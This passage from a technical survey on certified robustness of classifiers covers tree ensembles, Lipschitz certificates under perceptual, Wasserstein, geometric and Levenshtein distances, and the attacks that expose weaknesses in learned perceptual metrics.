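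An ensemble is harder to certify because its prediction depends on combinations of leaves, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the smallest change that fools an ensemble is NP-hard. A quicker method takes the worst leaf that each tree could reach within the allowed distance and adds up the scores of those leaves. The sum is a valid lower bound on the ensemble's score, though there may be no single input that reaches all of those leaves.

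Andriushchenko and Hein showed in 2019 how to efficiently compute exact ℓ∞ certificates for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with one split each. Each stump uses one feature, and an ℓ∞ limit lets each feature change independently, so we can find the worst change to each feature separately and add the effects.

Their method for larger trees certified 87.5% of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and 25.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. SortNet later reached 93.4% and 40.4%. Lipschitz networks are therefore well ahead of these trees on images, but may not be on tables, where single features and thresholds are often more informative.

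Andriushchenko and Hein also tested their trees on medical tables, and Murray's study of rounding errors applied one Lipschitz certifier to images and to a table of particle-physics measurements. Neither comparison shows whether a certified radius is more meaningful on tables than on images, because that depends on the features' tolerances rather than certified accuracy. The case for tables therefore relies mainly on the argument about tolerances and on separate examples such as the LHCb trigger.

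## Replacing pixel distance with another metric

No fixed set of pixel tolerances suits every photograph, so researchers have looked for distances that depend on what an image shows. They have also certified robustness to rotations measured in degrees, camera movements in centimetres and text edits in characters. Brau and colleagues point out that deriving a Lipschitz certificate requires neither an ℓp norm nor an image.

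### What the certificate needs from a distance

The margin formula works for any distance d between inputs. If moving from x to x′ changes the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score by at most K·d(x, x′), a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/K, measured in d.

A valid metric can still be useless. For example, we could set the distance between any two different images to 1. A certificate with a radius below 1 would then cover only the original image, and a larger radius would cover every image.

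Squared distances cause a different problem. If a score can change by at most K times the squared distance between two inputs, it must be constant. Moving a distance D in n equal steps changes the score by at most K(D/n)² per step, or KD²/n in total, which approaches zero as n grows. Squared distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours but 4 from end to end. Several perceptual distances are squares, so we have to take the square root before using them in a Lipschitz bound.

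### Learned perceptual distances

Blurring a photograph can make it look very different while changing it little in ℓ2. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tried to match human judgment better by comparing how a trained network responds to two images. They call their distance learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), and compute it as follows:

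1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the outputs of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of channel values.
2. Scale each list to Euclidean length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight and take the squared ℓ2 distance between the two images' lists.
4. Average these squared distances over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

The weights come from a dataset of 484,000 human judgments. In the main test, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The table shows how often each measure agreed with an individual person's choice.

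| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet features, before fitting the weights | 68.9% |
| VGG features, before fitting the weights | 67.0% |
| ℓ2 distance | 63.2% |
| Structural similarity | 63.1% |

ℓ2 scores above the 50% expected from guessing, and AlexNet scores about halfway between ℓ2 and people. Fitting the weights usually added about another percentage point on the outputs of real image-processing programs.

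Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) used LPIPS to limit how much an attack could change an image. They left out the square in LPIPS so that their version obeys the triangle inequality. To test this distance, they showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. Because this correlation is based on averages over groups of images, LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

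They then trained classifiers against changes within an LPIPS limit and tested them on 100 ImageNet classes with five other attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. The best of these classifiers, which had not been trained against any of the five, withstood all of them on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. One reason is that equally noticeable attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp distances, so a single LPIPS limit can cover all of them.

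These results were measured under attack and are not certified. LPIPS training helped against the five other attacks, but the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, so the classifier was not robust throughout the LPIPS ball.

### Attacks on perceptual distances

A perceptual distance can fail by giving a small value to images that look different or a large value to images that look alike. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) produced both failures in LPIPS. For the first, they moved a photograph towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked nothing like the original. For the second, they made barely visible changes that raised the VGG version of LPIPS to about three times the average distance between different photographs in their dataset.

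In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) found that the second failure is very common. With ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, they raised LPIPS above 0.5 on nearly all validation images from the 100 ImageNet classes. They take 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues as the level at which people notice a difference, but the comparison is approximate because Laidlaw and colleagues use the unsquared distance.

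Other perceptual metrics share this weakness with LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases where people unanimously agreed which of two distorted images was closer to an original. They found that imperceptible changes could reverse the ranking produced by every metric they tested.

There are two main ways to make LPIPS harder to attack. E-LPIPS applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescaling to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many such transformations, so an attacker has to fool all the versions at once. The first attack moved images only about a fifth as far in ℓ2 as it did with LPIPS, and agreement with people stayed at 69%. R-LPIPS instead refits the channel weights on attacked images. On distortions produced by neural networks, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 lowered the human-agreement score of LPIPS from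 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds on image models that already resist attacks but, like E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS, gives no proof of robustness.

Changing the metric also changes how robust a classifier appears. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with LPIPS, and it kept 9.8% accuracy under their strongest attack at an LPIPS limit of 0.5. When Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues instead set the limit at 0.5 in R-LPIPS, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Part of the drop may occur because R-LPIPS gives lower values to many attacked images, so the same limit allows larger changes.

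### What a certificate in a learned distance would cover

Suppose a network φ turns images into features, and we define the distance between two images x and y as ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖2. If a classifier applies a 1-Lipschitz function to these features, its scores are 1-Lipschitz in the learned distance, and a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/√2.

This certificate is valid for any φ, even a bad one. If φ gives a cat and a dog almost the same features, both images can lie inside the certified ball, just as an altered digit can lie inside a pixel ball. If an invisible change to an image moves its features a long way, the certificate does not cover that change, although it should. LPIPS fails in both ways, so a classifier's guarantee based on it would have both faults.

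The radius in the learned distance also implies a radius in pixels. If φ has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, a pixel change of length s moves the features by at most Ls, so the ℓ2 radius is at least m/(√2·L). For an ordinary network, the best provable L may be so large that this radius is negligible. A radius in pixels does not imply a radius in the learned distance, because two images can have similar features and still be far apart in pixels.

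### LipSim

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) make L equal to 1 by computing the features with a 1-Lipschitz network. They train it to imitate DreamSim, a perceptual distance that combines the features of three large image models, and then train it further on human judgments. A final step brings every feature vector f(x) to length 1, and the distance between images x and y is the cosine distance, 1 − f(x)·f(y).

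If we change the first image by δ, the distance changes by

|(f(x+δ) − f(x))·f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖2 · ‖f(y)‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖2.

The first inequality is Hölder's inequality for ℓ2, and the second uses the Lipschitz bound and the fact that f(y) has length 1. A pixel-norm bound therefore carries over to the perceptual distance.

The same argument certifies a choice between two candidate images, a and b. The difference between their distances from x is f(x)·(f(a) − f(b)), up to sign, so it changes by at most ‖f(a) − f(b)‖2 for each unit of pixel change. If the distances are 0.10 and 0.22 and the candidates' features are 0.6 apart, no change to x with ℓ2 norm below 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 can reverse the choice. The general margin formula gives a radius of only 0.06.

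| Test on human judgments | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, unaltered images | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| Under an ℓ2 attack of 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |

A second version of LipSim, trained for larger margins, matches human judgments on 82.9% of unaltered images. Its certified agreement is 66.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. These certificates cover changes to the reference image while the two candidates stay fixed.

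The Lipschitz bound stops small pixel changes from producing large perceptual distances, but it does not stop different-looking images from having a small perceptual distance. A network that gave every image the same features would satisfy it. The bound is also uninformative for slight shifts, because cosine distance cannot exceed 2, while moving the white bar from the earlier digit example by one pixel changes the image by 6.3 in ℓ2 distance.

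*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) instead uses an image generator to define changes to an image. It applies randomized smoothing to the generator's internal coordinates and, separately, to a list of human-readable concepts that describe the image. The meaning of these certificates depends on the generator and the concepts, just as that of a certificate in a learned distance depends on the features.

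### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to rearrange the light in one into the other, where work is the amount of light moved times the distance it travels. Computing it requires no trained network. Shifting the white bar in the digit example by one pixel moves twenty units of light by two pixels, giving a Wasserstein distance of 40. Moving a ten-pixel stroke to an empty area ten pixels away gives 100. The ℓ2 distance reverses the order, with 6.3 for the harmless shift and 4.5 for the moved stroke.

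A Lipschitz certificate in this distance depends on how much a score's weights differ between neighbouring pixels. Moving one unit of light from pixel i to pixel j changes a linear score by wj − wi. If distance is measured along rows and columns, and neighbouring weights differ by at most 0.02, each unit of work changes the score by at most 0.02. An image whose score is 1 above the threshold then has a certified radius of 50, which covers the shifted bar but not the moved stroke. For a nonlinear score, the partial derivatives at neighbouring pixels must differ by at most 0.02 at every input.

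This distance handles brightness changes poorly. The standard definition requires both images to have the same total light, so we have to rescale them first. Suppose a 28×28 image is black except for the 40-pixel white bar. If we brighten every pixel by 0.15, three quarters of the light ends up spread evenly over the image. After rescaling, this harmless change produces a much larger distance than the shift does.

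### Rotations and camera movements

We can certify a classifier against a family of transformations and measure the size of a change by the transformation's parameter instead of by a distance between images. A certificate for rotations of up to 5 degrees covers every angle in that range, even though the rotated images may be far from the original in every norm.

Several ordinary ℓ2 certificates together can cover such a family. As the white bar slides by one pixel, interpolation gradually darkens one column and brightens another, so the image follows a straight path of length 6.3 in pixel space. If a Lipschitz network makes the same prediction at seven evenly spaced points along this path, each with a certified radius of at least 0.5, the seven balls cover the whole path. A single ball would need a radius of 6.3 and would have to include the image with the stroke erased. The number of evaluations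 grows quickly when several parameters can change at once.

Dedicated verifiers calculate how the pixels vary with the parameters of a geometric transformation. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, which handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. It combines linear bounds with Lipschitz optimization and runs on graphics processors. They report that it is more precise and efficient than earlier tools.

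*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies classifiers against changes caused by camera movement. Its example is a classifier that helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach by detecting whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The developers trained this network without a robustness objective, so the figures do not show what a network trained for such certificates could achieve. But an engineer can compare 10 cm or 1 degree directly with how much the camera moves in flight, just as they can compare a bound on a tabular feature with the tolerance of the sensor that measures it.

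### Counting edits to a text

Texts vary in length, so they have no fixed set of coordinates for an ℓp norm. Comparing texts position by position works badly even when their lengths match. Adding a letter at the start moves every later letter by one place, much as shifting an image moves every pixel. The Levenshtein distance avoids this by counting the fewest characters we must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are 1 apart.

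Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built Lipschitz networks for this distance. Their networks turn each character into a vector, apply a convolution, add up the results over all positions and compute the class scores. Hidden layers contain real-valued vectors, so they need a more general distance called ERP. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its ℓp norm, and replacing one costs the norm of the difference. The bound then follows layer by layer:

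1. One edit to the text changes the list of character vectors by at most M, the largest norm of any character vector or of the difference between two.
2. A convolution that spans q positions uses each vector q times. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the operator norms of its q weight matrices.
3. The gap between two class scores changes by at most the dual norm of the difference between their weights, for each unit of ERP distance.

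The product of these constants is the most that one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by this product, rounded down. During training, the program divides each layer by its constant so that the product is at most 1. A margin of 2.7 then guarantees that the prediction stays the same after any two edits.

The ℓp norm therefore remains in the hidden layers, and the best choice of p depends on the data. The table shows results for news articles (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB). The robust accuracy comes from trying every possible single edit.

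| Dataset | Hidden norm | Clean | Robust to one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | ℓ1 | 69.6% | 54.4% | 34.5% | 12.5% |
| AG-News | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| AG-News | ℓ∞ | 65.2% | 47.9% | 32.3% | 11.6% |
| IMDB | ℓ1 | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| IMDB | ℓ2 | 60.6% | 46.7% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| IMDB | ℓ∞ | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

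The certificates miss much of the real robustness. For AG-News with ℓ2, 62.1% of the articles withstand every possible single edit, but the Lipschitz bound proves this for only 38.8%. The bound is faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per article compared with 29 seconds for trying up to 85,686 variants. Trying every pair of edits would take far too long.

The constraint also reduces accuracy. On a set of short film-review sentences, an unconstrained network with ℓ2 distances reached 87.2% on validation data but had no certified predictions. The constrained network reached 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. Longer texts were easier to certify, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to each character mattering less.

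The method does not extend directly to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and their input is usually split into groups of characters called tokens, so a bound would also have to cover how an edit changes the grouping. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems because it uses only the classifier's outputs. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies robustness to edits by deleting random parts of a text and taking a vote. The certificate holds even when the distance is not a metric. For example, if only deletions count, the distance is not symmetric, because one deletion turns "cart" into "cat" but no number of deletions turns "cat" into "cart".

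Edits are easy to understand, but counting them is an imperfect way to measure changes in meaning. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit and can reverse a review, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five and leaves the meaning intact. A certificate that covers one edit can therefore require a wrong answer, just as a certificate for a pixel ball can when the ball contains a different digit. With text, a person can find many of these cases by trying a few edits.
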